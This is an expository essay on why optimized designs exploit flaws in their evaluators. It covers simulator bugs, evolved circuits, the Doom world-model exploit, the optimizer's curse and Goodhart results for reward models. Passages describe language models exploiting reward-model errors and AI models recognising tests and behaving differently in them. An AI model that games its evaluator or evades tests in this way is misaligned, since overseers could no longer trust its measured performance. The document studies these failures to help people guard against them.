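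A formula can also fail without any arithmetic error if the search applies it to conditions its makers never considered. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped molecule called a buckyball. The physicists supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between carbon atoms, and arrangements with lower calculated energy scored better. The search got a good score by putting every atom at the same point in space.

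Real atoms cannot overlap, but the formula gave the arrangement a very low energy. The physicists had presumably checked the formula on plausible arrangements, where atoms keep their distance, so its accuracy there did not guarantee accuracy for overlapping atoms. They changed the formula to rule out overlaps and ran the search again. It returned another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

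These stories come mostly from the researchers' own recollections. The collection's organizers chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly because they were entertaining, so they can't be used to estimate how often simulators fail like this. Sims's account has support from the time. He warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy into the simulation, and even rounding errors. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he also points to a video with outtakes of creatures that had found unexpected ways to cheat.

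### Odd results that do not depend on a simulator error

Some of the strangest winning designs exploited the scoring rule while obeying the laws of physics. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over land, the search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, some adding a somersault to travel further. A real tower also moves quickly as it falls, so the fault was in the scoring. Sims fixed it by letting each creature collapse and settle before measuring its speed.

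Peter Krcah, who also evolved jumping creatures, ran into two scoring faults. He first measured the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. He then measured how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. This time the search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. It didn't jump, but it scored almost ten times as much as earlier jumpers.

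An error in a program may also be harmless if the result will be used in that same program. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. The player completed the first level in an unusual sequence that kept the game from advancing to the next level, while the platforms blinked and the points kept accumulating. The best known score for a program rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. If the aim is a high score in this version of Q\*bert, the strategy works as well after the search as during it, so there is no reality gap. It would be a failure only if the researchers wanted a player that was good at the game in the ordinary sense.

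A simulator's mistakes can also make a task harder for a search algorithm. Moriarty and Miikkulainen changed their simulator of a robot arm, and evolving controllers for it then took five times as long as before. They found that they had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor in the simulation. The successful controllers compensated by turning the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

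### Simulators learned from data

Programmers wrote all of these simulators by hand. A neural network can also serve as a simulator if it is trained on recordings of a game or physical process to predict what happens next. Such a network, often called a *world model*, can replace the original during the search. Ha and Schmidhuber tried this in *World Models* (2018) with a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and a player passes if it survives for more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

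Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, M, used these numbers, the player's action and its own memory of earlier steps to predict the probabilities of different next pictures and whether the player would die. The researchers could then run a whole imitation game without Doom by repeatedly choosing one of the predicted pictures and feeding it back into M.

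They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a controller inside the imitation. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. Each generation had 64 candidates, each scored by its average over 16 games.

In early experiments, the search found controllers whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing during some games. If a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it disappear, which no movement does in the actual game. These controllers exploited a mistaken connection that M, the learned model of the game, had formed between the player's movements and the fireballs.

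Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why this was easy. M had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random players seldom reached, and the search could find controllers that led there. The controller also received M's internal memory as part of its input, which they compare to letting a player see a game engine's entire memory instead of only the screen. The search could therefore look for movements that changed M's memory in useful ways.

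Errors in a learned simulator can also be harder to locate than a bug in collision code. The compression network learned to reproduce pictures without any information about which details mattered. It copied the brick pattern on the side walls of the room but did not always get the number of monsters right, an error that a programmer writing the game by hand would be unlikely to make.

### Why more randomness helped

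The researchers could adjust how randomly the program chose among M's predictions. This setting is the *temperature*. At a low temperature, the program almost always chooses the most likely outcome. At a higher temperature, less likely outcomes occur more often. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the actual game, with these average scores and spreads:

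| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play averaged 210 in Doom, and the best entry on a public leaderboard averaged 820. The controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 was almost perfect in the learned model but slightly worse than random play in Doom. Of the five controllers, the one with the highest score in the learned model was the worst in Doom.

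At very low temperatures the monsters did not fire, whatever the player did. Suppose a monster has a 2% chance of starting to fire at each step. A program that follows this probability will produce a fireball about every 50 steps, but one that always chooses the more likely outcome will never produce any. The high score at 0.10 therefore did not require a clever trick with the fireballs, because the imitation no longer contained any. Almost any controller could survive all 2,100 steps, so dodging gave a controller little advantage in the search.

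Raising the temperature to 1.00 brought the fireballs back, and the controllers had to learn to avoid them. The added randomness at higher temperatures probably helped by making the tricks less reliable. A controller that extinguishes fireballs depends on M responding to certain movements in a certain way. If the same movements lead to different pictures from one game to the next, the trick often fails, but moving out of a fireball's path is still useful.

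The imitation at 1.15 was also harder than Doom. Fireballs took less predictable paths, and players sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller that could survive this scored higher in Doom than in the imitation, 1,092 against 918. At 1.30, the imitation was so difficult that the controllers learned less, although their results in Doom varied less from game to game.

The best temperature is therefore a compromise, and the researchers could find it only by testing controllers in the actual game. They appear to report just one trained controller for each temperature, so some of the difference between 868 and 1,092 may be luck. The jump from under 200 to 868 is much too large to dismiss as luck.

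For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between the model and the actual game. The controller would play the game, and the model would learn from the new recordings before training continued. This would give the model data from situations that the controller reaches but random play may never produce. One round was enough for their fairly simple tasks, so they did not test how well repeated rounds work.

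Dharna and colleagues returned to the Doom experiment in 2026 because developers increasingly train agents inside learned simulators instead of hand-written ones. They point out that when a learned model replaces the environment, its errors in effect become laws of physics for the agent. A learned model can take much less computation to run than a detailed physics simulation, so a developer can run many more trials in it. The extra trials are useful where the model is right, but they also give the search more chances to reach the places where it is wrong.

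### Brooks's warning about simulated robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed reasons to distrust simulated robots at a conference in Paris in December 1991, well before these experiments. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, he called it a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. He argued that real sensors and motors behave differently from simulated ones, and that the dynamics of the real world are very hard to simulate.

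Brooks's argument applies even to programs that exploit nothing. If a person writes a program that relies on a perfectly accurate distance sensor, the robot may hit a wall when its real sensor is slightly wrong. An optimizer makes the problem worse by trying thousands of programs and keeping those that best suit the simulated sensor. Electronic circuits can fail in the same way. An AND gate that evolved in simulation at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did not work on the real chip.

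Even so, Brooks expected researchers would have to do much of the work in simulation to save time. One experiment in the mid-1990s took 65 hours to evolve a controller for 100 generations on a Khepera, a small real robot. Real robots also run out of power and break.

Thompson and colleagues thought that anyone using a simulation should build and test the evolved designs at regular intervals. They were also sceptical of Hugo de Garis's plan to speed up the search by putting a simulated environment on a chip, next to the evolving controller. The environment could run many times faster than the real world, but the finished controller would have to work at normal speed. An engineer could slow a clocked circuit by slowing its clock, but could not adjust an unclocked circuit this way. Even if the simulated walls and sensors were perfect, the controller might therefore react at the wrong speed in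 a real room.

### When simulation was good enough

Brooks's near certainty was too strong as a general rule. In 2006 NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three small satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The antennas were short pieces of wire with several odd bends. The algorithm scored candidate shapes in a simulator that calculates the currents in a wire and the radio waves they produce. Engineers then built the evolved designs and measured them before the flight.

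This simulator remained accurate when the search moved to unconventional designs, because the equations for electric currents and radio waves apply to an oddly bent wire as well as to a straight one. Layzell saw a weakness here in commercial circuit simulators, whose makers had tuned them to conventional arrangements of transistors. An antenna also has no moving parts, so the simulator did not need the rules for collisions and friction that caused so much trouble in Sims's work.

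Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built real robots from crawlers that evolved in simulation, according to *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* (Taylor and Massey, 2001). Lipson and Pollack succeeded by simulating only slow movement. Their simulator was *quasi-static*, meaning it treated motion as a series of resting positions and calculated each one by finding the arrangement with the lowest energy. This ignores momentum, which matters little for a robot that crawls slowly. Ignoring momentum also removes the kind of error that propelled Sims's swimmers, because a body without simulated momentum cannot build up speed by twitching.

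In 2023 another group used an even simpler simulation to evolve walking controllers for a six-legged robot. The evaluator calculated a foot's position from the lengths of the leg's three segments and the angles of its three joints. The robot had to walk one metre in a straight line while staying stable. All six legs make the same movement at different times, so the evaluator scored one leg's movement through 20 positions, ten on the ground and ten in the air. The group evolved two kinds of controller, a small neural network and a digital circuit. On the real robot, the two performed equally well, keeping a steady heading and a level body.

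The leg simulation contained almost no physics, but it hardly needed any for this task. The controllers set how far each motor should turn, up to 15 degrees at a time, and the motors were a type that moves to a commanded angle. If the motors reach their angles and the feet do not slip, geometry is enough to predict where the legs will go. Both conditions are easy to meet in a slow, stable walk on flat ground.

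The digital circuit was also less able to exploit its chip than Thompson's tone discriminator. The group ran it on a real FPGA during the search, while a processor on the same chip simulated the robot. But they allowed signals to pass only forward through five layers of logic, and the evolving bits could not change the FPGA's physical wiring. The finished circuit then controlled the robot from a different model of FPGA board, where a circuit like Thompson's would probably not have worked.

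The same leg simulation would be a poor choice for evolving a fast run. A running robot has momentum, its feet may slip, and its motors may be too weak to reach the commanded angles in time. None of this appears in the geometry, so a search that rewarded speed could choose leg movements that no real motor can follow.

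## Are these two failures or one, and why does more search make them worse?

A circuit that picks up radio waves relies on a real effect that its designers overlooked, while a creature that swims by twitching relies on an effect that exists only in a program. To decide whether these are two failures or one, we can ask three questions about each effect: is it in the designers' abstraction, is it in the evaluator, and is it in the place of use?

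| Effect the solution relied on | In the abstraction? | In the evaluator? | In the place of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator: unexplained physical behaviour of one chip | No | Yes | Yes on that chip, only partly on others |
| Evolved radio: radio waves from nearby computers | No | Yes | Only near similar computers |
| Sims's swimmers: energy from time-step errors | No | Yes | No |
| Doom controllers: movements that extinguish fireballs | No | Yes | No |

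In all four cases, the evaluator contained an effect that the designers' abstraction lacked. The chip had stray capacitance, which a logic diagram leaves out, and the simulated water gave free energy for twitching, which no one expects of water. Both failures have the same cause, which is that the score depends on the evaluator the designers built and not on the abstraction they had in mind.

The cases differ only in the last column. A physical effect is real, so it may persist in use, and engineers can sometimes make sure that it does. For example, Layzell's circuits that needed an oscilloscope could presumably have gone to a customer with a 10-megohm resistor in its place. Engineers can't do the same for a simulated creature that gains energy by twitching, because twitching doesn't create energy in a real pond.

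The abstraction still matters, because it determines what the designers will think to check. The engineers' theory and the simulator both included the currents in the ST5 antennas, and the same currents flowed in space, so nobody was surprised when the antennas worked. When the abstraction leaves out an effect, whether that effect is present where the design is used is a matter of luck until someone finds it.

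### How selection inflates a score

The common cause can be put into numbers by splitting each candidate's score in two:

score = true value + error

A candidate's true value is how well it would do where it will be used. The error is everything else in the score, whether it comes from a noisy thermometer, a quirk of one chip or a bug in the collision code. Suppose true value and error vary independently from candidate to candidate, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

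If a candidate has a high score, some of it is probably true value and some is probably error. For normal distributions, the expected split follows the variances:

expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of any score is real. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, and halving that gives its expected true value:

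| Candidates tested | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The errors average zero over all the candidates, but the winner's error tends to be positive because a lucky error makes a candidate more likely to win. If the engineers retested the best of 1,000 candidates with a fresh, independent error, its score would fall from 4.58 to 2.29 on average, even though the candidate itself hadn't changed.

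Searching through 1,000 candidates instead of 10 more than doubles both the overestimate, from 1.09 to 2.29, and the true value of the chosen design. In this model, more search makes the score more misleading but still produces a better design, so an engineer who knows this has no reason to stop early. More search makes the design worse only under other assumptions about the errors.

Using several evaluators helps, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose the engineers score each of the 1,000 candidates on ten evaluators and take the mean. If the ten errors are independent, the variance of the mean error drops to 0.1, and the winner's expected true value rises from 2.29 to about 3.09, compared with 3.24 for a perfect evaluator. But if the evaluators share half of their error variance, averaging cannot reduce that half. The error variance is then 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55, and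 the expected true value is about 2.60. Even an unlimited number of such evaluators would raise it only to about 2.65.

Shared error can also change how best to spend a budget. Scoring 1,000 candidates ten times each takes 10,000 tests. Using those tests to score 10,000 candidates once each would produce a winner with an expected true value of about 2.72. That is lower than with ten independent evaluators but higher than with ten that share half their error. Much of the error in the earlier experiments was shared. Ten runs of Sims's early simulator would have rewarded the same twitch ten times, and ten readings from one chip all include that chip's quirks.

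### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the inflation of the winner's score the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when managers estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected shortfall.

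The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that the disappointment shrinks more slowly than they first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper. The decision-maker can therefore pick the best option and still find that it falls short of its estimate.

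The same arithmetic appears in work on language models. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score, the winning prompt has probably benefited from favourable noise. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) splits a score into utility and error in the same way for AI agents that repeatedly edit a program and keep the best version.

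Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods before choosing, which in the simplest case means pulling it towards the average. In the worked example, that means halving every score. Halving corrects the engineers' expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so they would still build the same design.

The ranking changes only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.1. The adjusted values are 1.5 and 1.82, so the second candidate now ranks higher. To make this correction, an engineer has to know how large the errors are for each kind of candidate, which is feasible for a noisy thermometer but much harder for a simulator bug that nobody has found.

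A simulator's errors are likely to be unequal if its makers have checked it only on conventional designs. Suppose nine candidates in ten are conventional, with an error variance of 0.1, and one in ten is strange, with an error variance of 9. The true values have the same distribution in both groups. More than 99% of the candidates that score above 4 will be strange, and on average only a tenth of their score will be real. A conventional design with a score of 2 would be a far better choice. This may be why so many winning designs in the earlier experiments looked bizarre. A search that can reach strange designs will tend to pick them if the evaluator is least reliable on them, even if they are no better on average.

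### Simulation optimization bias

A related result applies to robots trained in simulation. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider an engineer who doesn't know the exact physics of a robot, such as its masses, friction and delays. The engineer draws n sets of plausible values at random, which gives n slightly different simulators, and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy will probably look better than it is, because the search has fitted it to those particular n simulators. Muratore and colleagues call the difference *simulation optimization bias* and show that on average it is never negative:

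E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average score on the n sampled simulators, J(θ) is its average score over all possible simulators, and E is the average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn.

In every sample, the policy that scores best on that sample scores at least as well as any fixed policy θ. The average winning score across samples is therefore at least as high as the fixed policy's average score, which is its true score, J(θ). Because this holds for every fixed policy, including the one that is truly best, the average winning score cannot be lower than the best true score.

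Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The person doesn't know which planet it is and wants to set the spring so that they fly as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the bias is about 0.9 metres, and it shrinks on average as the sample grows.

Their training method, SPOTA, estimates the size of the problem to decide when to stop. It first trains a candidate policy on one set of sampled simulators. It then draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. It compares the candidate with each reference on the simulators where that reference trained, using the same starting positions and noise for both. The reference has an advantage on those simulators, but if it outperforms the candidate by a large margin, the candidate was probably fitted too closely to its own. SPOTA calculates an upper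 confidence bound on the average margin and stops when the bound is at or below a threshold the engineer chose. Otherwise, it repeats the process with more simulators.

The researchers tried the resulting policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate to roll a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For comparison, they trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values. These policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on varied simulators succeeded in most cases without further training.

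This is good evidence that a policy can fit one simulator too closely, but weaker evidence for the stopping rule. The researchers also tested an older method, EPOpt, which varies the simulator without using SPOTA's rule. Its policies usually transferred too, so varying the simulator may explain most of the successful transfer.

The bound also covers only some of the error. It compares simulators with one another, so it can show that a policy depends on a particular friction value, but not that every simulator leaves something out. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real machine falls within the range of simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee. All the policies had more trouble with the real pole than with the ball, and the researchers blamed effects missing from their model, such as wear on a plastic gear. In the worked example's terms, such an omission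 is shared error, which adding more simulators of the same kind will not reduce.

### When more search makes the design worse

If errors are normally distributed, an error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much more common. Formally, the chance that the error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

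If both true value and error are normally distributed, a very high score most likely means that both are fairly high. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, it most likely means an enormous error and an ordinary true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score needed for selection eventually brings the expected true value of the selected candidates back to the average of all candidates, which is no better than choosing at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected true value keeps rising, as long as true values have no upper limit. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

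Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models that developers train with a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to score answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same outputs. They hope that a model that stays close to the original won't exploit the reward model's mistakes. With heavy-tailed errors, this can fail completely. A model could give its usual answer 9,999 times in 10,000 and, the remaining time, give one that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million. Its average reward would rise by about 100. When errors are heavy-tailed, the original model's answers get extreme scores often enough that the penalty for this change can be as close to zero as one likes.

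The two reward models they examined did not seem to have this problem. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a language model with the larger one. One set of scores was ambiguous, but the others looked roughly normal. Searching directly for high-scoring text didn't find anything extreme either. But both models were small, and the search could cover only a tiny part of all possible texts.

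Nobody seems to have measured the tails of the errors in the simulators from the earlier experiments, but there is some reason to expect them to be heavy. Errors in a physics simulator can compound. Under the Euler method, a weight bouncing on a spring ten times a second would have more than a hundred trillion times its original energy within one simulated second. The formula for carbon atoms gave an absurdly good score to atoms that overlapped. Scores in physical tests usually have an upper limit. The output of Thompson's circuit could not go above 5 volts, so a quirk of the chip could add only a limited amount to the score. This limit may be a second difference between the two failures, besides whether the effect persists in use.

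A simulator's score can be capped too, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score cannot have heavy-tailed error. But capping a score can create a scoring fault. In their example of a stock-trading program, a reward with upper and lower limits does not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### How much search is too much?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of stricter selection depends on the tail of the error distribution. With normal errors, the correlation between score and true value among the top candidates fades extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. With errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the correlation can become negative. From this they derive a rough warning that if score and true value have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, selecting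 more strictly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. Most engineers would consider such an evaluator very good and would use it to pick one design out of thousands, which is far stricter than either limit.

Experiments with artificial data support the general pattern. *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports tests that took the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates and tracked its true value. With normally distributed errors, more candidates always helped. With the heaviest-tailed errors, the true value first rose and then fell, at all six levels of correlation between score and true value. A higher correlation moved the downturn and made it milder but did not remove it. Errors with only slightly heavy tails produced no downturn within 512 candidates, so a heavy tail may do no harm in a short search.

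Heavy tails do not always cause failure. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. Even with heavy-tailed scores, taking the best of more answers can keep helping if correct answers produce most of the extreme scores. The search method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that choosing the best of n answers avoids the severe failure that training with a KL penalty allows. When answers are drawn at random, n limits how extreme the scores are likely to get, whereas training can raise the probability of a single extreme answer. This result covers moderately heavy tails but not power laws, so it is compatible with the downturns in *Whether or Where?*.

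In a real project, engineers can see only the sum of the true value and the error. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can therefore work out in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization. The Doom experiment fits the first claim, because the researchers could find the best temperature only by playing the actual game. The experiment also suggests that when real tests are practical, engineers can check some candidates where they will be used and stop optimizing when the true values fall.

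### Errors that depend on the candidate

None of the results for independent errors cover cases where a design's error is related to its true value. Kwa and colleagues think this happens in practice. They cite earlier experiments in which stronger optimization against a reward model eventually made a language model's answers worse. Independent, light-tailed errors cannot produce that decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

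Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If true value and error are normal, the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of b, and c is the covariance between them, the real share of a very high score is

(1 + c) / (1 + b + 2c)

With b = 1 and c = 0, the share is one half, as in the worked example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. If b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of −1. More search then makes the design steadily worse, even without heavy tails.

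Feldt's aircraft brakes show how such a relationship can arise. Extreme braking increased the error and reduced the true value at the same time.

Kwa and colleagues describe a less direct relationship, in which an evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad candidates but makes normally distributed errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the winners' expected true value tends to 0. It seems to tend instead to 1, the top of the unreliable range, but either way it stops improving as the score rises.

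### Errors that the search helps to create

In the model, candidates are also independent draws, but evolution and reinforcement learning build on candidates that scored well earlier, so errors can accumulate. A creature that gained a little speed by twitching would have had many offspring, and those that twitched faster would have gained more speed.

As a rough calculation, suppose a population has the same distribution of true values and errors as in the worked example, and only the best fifth breeds, as in Sims's experiments. The parents' average score is about 1.98 above the population's, half of it true value and half error. If the offspring inherit both halves fully and mutation restores the variety, ten generations raise the average error by about 10. Random draws would almost never produce an error that large. Actual searches are slower because real offspring don't inherit both halves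 fully and most mutations do harm.

In this idealized population, true value rises as quickly as error. In reality, true value has a limit, since a body of a given size and strength can swim only so fast, but a simulator's errors may not. Once a search can no longer improve true value, it can raise the score only by enlarging the error. A long search can therefore produce better designs at first and better exploits later, even if the errors in the first random population were small and normal.

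Candidates can also change the conditions that determine the error. Cheney's search shrank its robots until the simulator used long, inaccurate time steps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss systems that recommend videos or news and, in doing so, change what users like. A test on a fixed set of past choices misses part of the system's effect in use. Their simplified simulation of one user shows that this feedback can be enough to make further optimization harmful. Measuring the errors before the search would not reveal such problems, because the search or the system causes them.

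Averaging over more tests also fails if a candidate can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, which has become a practical possibility with AI models. Such a candidate's score is inflated by the same amount in every test it recognizes. Because the tests then share the whole error, averaging ten of them is no more accurate than running one.

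## Can varying the test conditions or restricting the designs prevent them?

An error that every test shares remains after averaging. Engineers can instead vary the tests, so that an effect present in one is missing from the next, or forbid the designs that could exploit the effect. Either method can be used entirely on hardware or entirely in simulation.

### Several chips at once

Thompson's proposal to test each circuit on about ten chips led to two experiments. For the first, in 1998, he listed what could differ between copies of his tone discriminator. According to Gordon and Bentley, the list included temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations, packaging, nearby electronics, output load, and the circuit's position on the FPGA. He then evolved the final population of the original experiment further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of these conditions.

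Testing only at the limits takes less work than covering the whole range, but a circuit that works on a hot chip and on a cold one is not guaranteed to work at temperatures in between. Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in four out of five cases, which is encouraging for circuits that at first depended on one corner of one chip.

In 2000 Thompson and Layzell evolved a tone discriminator again, this time with robustness as the main aim. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides on the experiment, describe the procedure. The program kept only one circuit at a time. It made three random changes to the circuit's settings, scored the result on four FPGAs at once, and undid the changes if the score had fallen. The score on each chip was

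score = |A − B| / 2T − penalty

where A is the sum of the output readings for the 1 kHz tones, B is the sum for the 10 kHz tones, and T is the number of tones. The penalty applied to outputs that kept switching back and forth during a single tone. The circuit's overall score was the lowest of its four chip scores.

Ranking circuits by their lowest score across several chips, instead of their average, can change which circuit a search keeps. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on three chips and 0 on the fourth, while another scores 0.7 on all four. The first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70, so a search using averages would keep it even though it fails on one chip, while a search using the lowest score would keep the second.

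Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which each cell could use or ignore. The clock ticks 300 times while the 10 kHz tone is high and 3,000 times while the 1 kHz tone is high, and the FPGA's temperature barely affects its rate. The evolved circuit used the clock and, according to Silva and Floriano, worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature.

When the researchers entered the design into PSPICE's digital simulator, the simulated circuit behaved exactly like the real one. The original tone discriminator had never worked in simulation. A digital simulator doesn't model stray capacitance or coupling between neighbouring cells, so the new circuit cannot have needed them. The simulation result is better evidence that the circuit would work on another chip than good scores on four chips, which may happen to be alike.

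The simulation also showed many brief transient signals, which conventional designers avoid. Evolution had apparently found a circuit that fits the digital abstraction but the usual design methods would not have produced. Silva and Floriano say that nobody can explain exactly why it works. That seems truer of the original circuit than of this one, because engineers can follow every signal in a circuit they can simulate.

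Thompson and Layzell changed both the number of chips and the available clock, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The circuit probably needed both. Without a clock, it could have timed the tones only by the behaviour of its own components. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs depended on the temperature and the individual chip. But if Thompson and Layzell had tested on only one chip, a circuit that relied on a quirk of that chip could have scored as well as one that used the clock.

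### What several chips do not remove

Varying the chips doesn't prevent circuits from relying on effects that all the tests share. If Layzell had tested his oscillators on ten boards, each connected to an oscilloscope, circuits that needed the oscilloscope would have passed on all ten.

The Bell Labs oscillators also passed the test in a way that more chips would not have exposed. They produced a harmonic, a multiple of the target frequency, which the test recorded as the target frequency. This error, called *aliasing*, happens when an instrument takes readings too rarely. A 110 Hz wave sampled 100 times a second gives the same readings as a 10 Hz wave, because it completes one extra cycle between readings. The fault is in the measurement, so the remedy is to vary or raise the sampling rate.

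The varied conditions also have to stay in the test throughout the search. Researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory took circuits that failed or degraded at extreme temperatures and evolved them again at those temperatures, with a score that no longer rewarded performance at normal ones. All of the circuits recovered, but Gordon and Bentley report that after 200 generations they often worked worse at normal temperatures, where they had previously been perfect.

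Testing every candidate under every condition can be slow. Thompson and colleagues evolved a controller that steered a real robot away from walls using only 32 bits of memory and a few other components. They wanted it to keep working if any one bit became stuck at 0 or 1, which made 64 possible faults. Instead of testing them all on every candidate, Thompson found the fault that did the most damage to a typical member of the population and tested only that one. The early controllers tolerated most faults by chance, but they lost much of this tolerance as the search concentrated on the single worst fault. As the worst fault changed, the search eventually produced controllers that could tolerate any of the 64.

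### Shuffling the test signals

Engineers can sometimes remove an exploit without extra tests. In *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel describe experiments at Heidelberg University with a chip of 256 programmable transistors. A genetic algorithm configured a 5 × 5 corner of the chip as a logic gate. A NOR gate, for example, should output 5 volts when both inputs are low and 0 volts otherwise, regardless of its previous inputs.

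The evaluator applied 512 pairs of input voltages to each candidate, at less than 15 microseconds per pair. In the first 30 runs for each type of gate, it held one input constant and raised the other step by step from 0 to 5 volts. In the next 30 runs, it applied the changing input's voltages in random order. In the last 30, it also chose at random which input to hold constant. The researchers then tested the winners with rising, falling and random voltages, with either input held constant, and on a second chip in a different computer.

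For the NOR gate, most winners from the first 30 runs were useless in every test except the rising sweep. They must have used information in the order of the voltages. In a rising sweep, for example, the output should always switch at the same time, so a circuit could respond to the time since the sweep began instead of the voltage. This no longer worked when the order was random.

Shuffling only stopped the circuits from relying on the pattern it broke. Circuits from the second set of runs still did better when the test held constant the same input that had been held constant during their evolution. Only circuits from the last set performed about equally well in every test. Langeheine and colleagues concluded that the evaluation has to include every input situation the circuit will face.

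The best circuits also worked on the second chip, although the search had used only one. This may be because a logic gate, unlike a tone discriminator, does not have to measure time. An engineer may therefore need several chips for some tasks but not for others.

Random tests can also fail to produce a general design. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve circuits that multiply two small binary numbers, scoring them on only part of the multiplication table. The circuits did not learn to multiply in general, even when the researchers drew a new random part of the table for every generation. Other researchers suggested that every line of the table carries equally important information, so success on some lines is little evidence of success on the others. Evolved circuits have generalized to new cases in pattern recognition, where most real data contain a lot of repetition.

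### Jakobi's noisy robot simulators

Conditions are much easier to vary in simulation, where the programmer can change the friction of a floor by changing a number. Nick Jakobi, at Sussex, varied simulated conditions in the mid-1990s to counter the reality gap that had worried Brooks.

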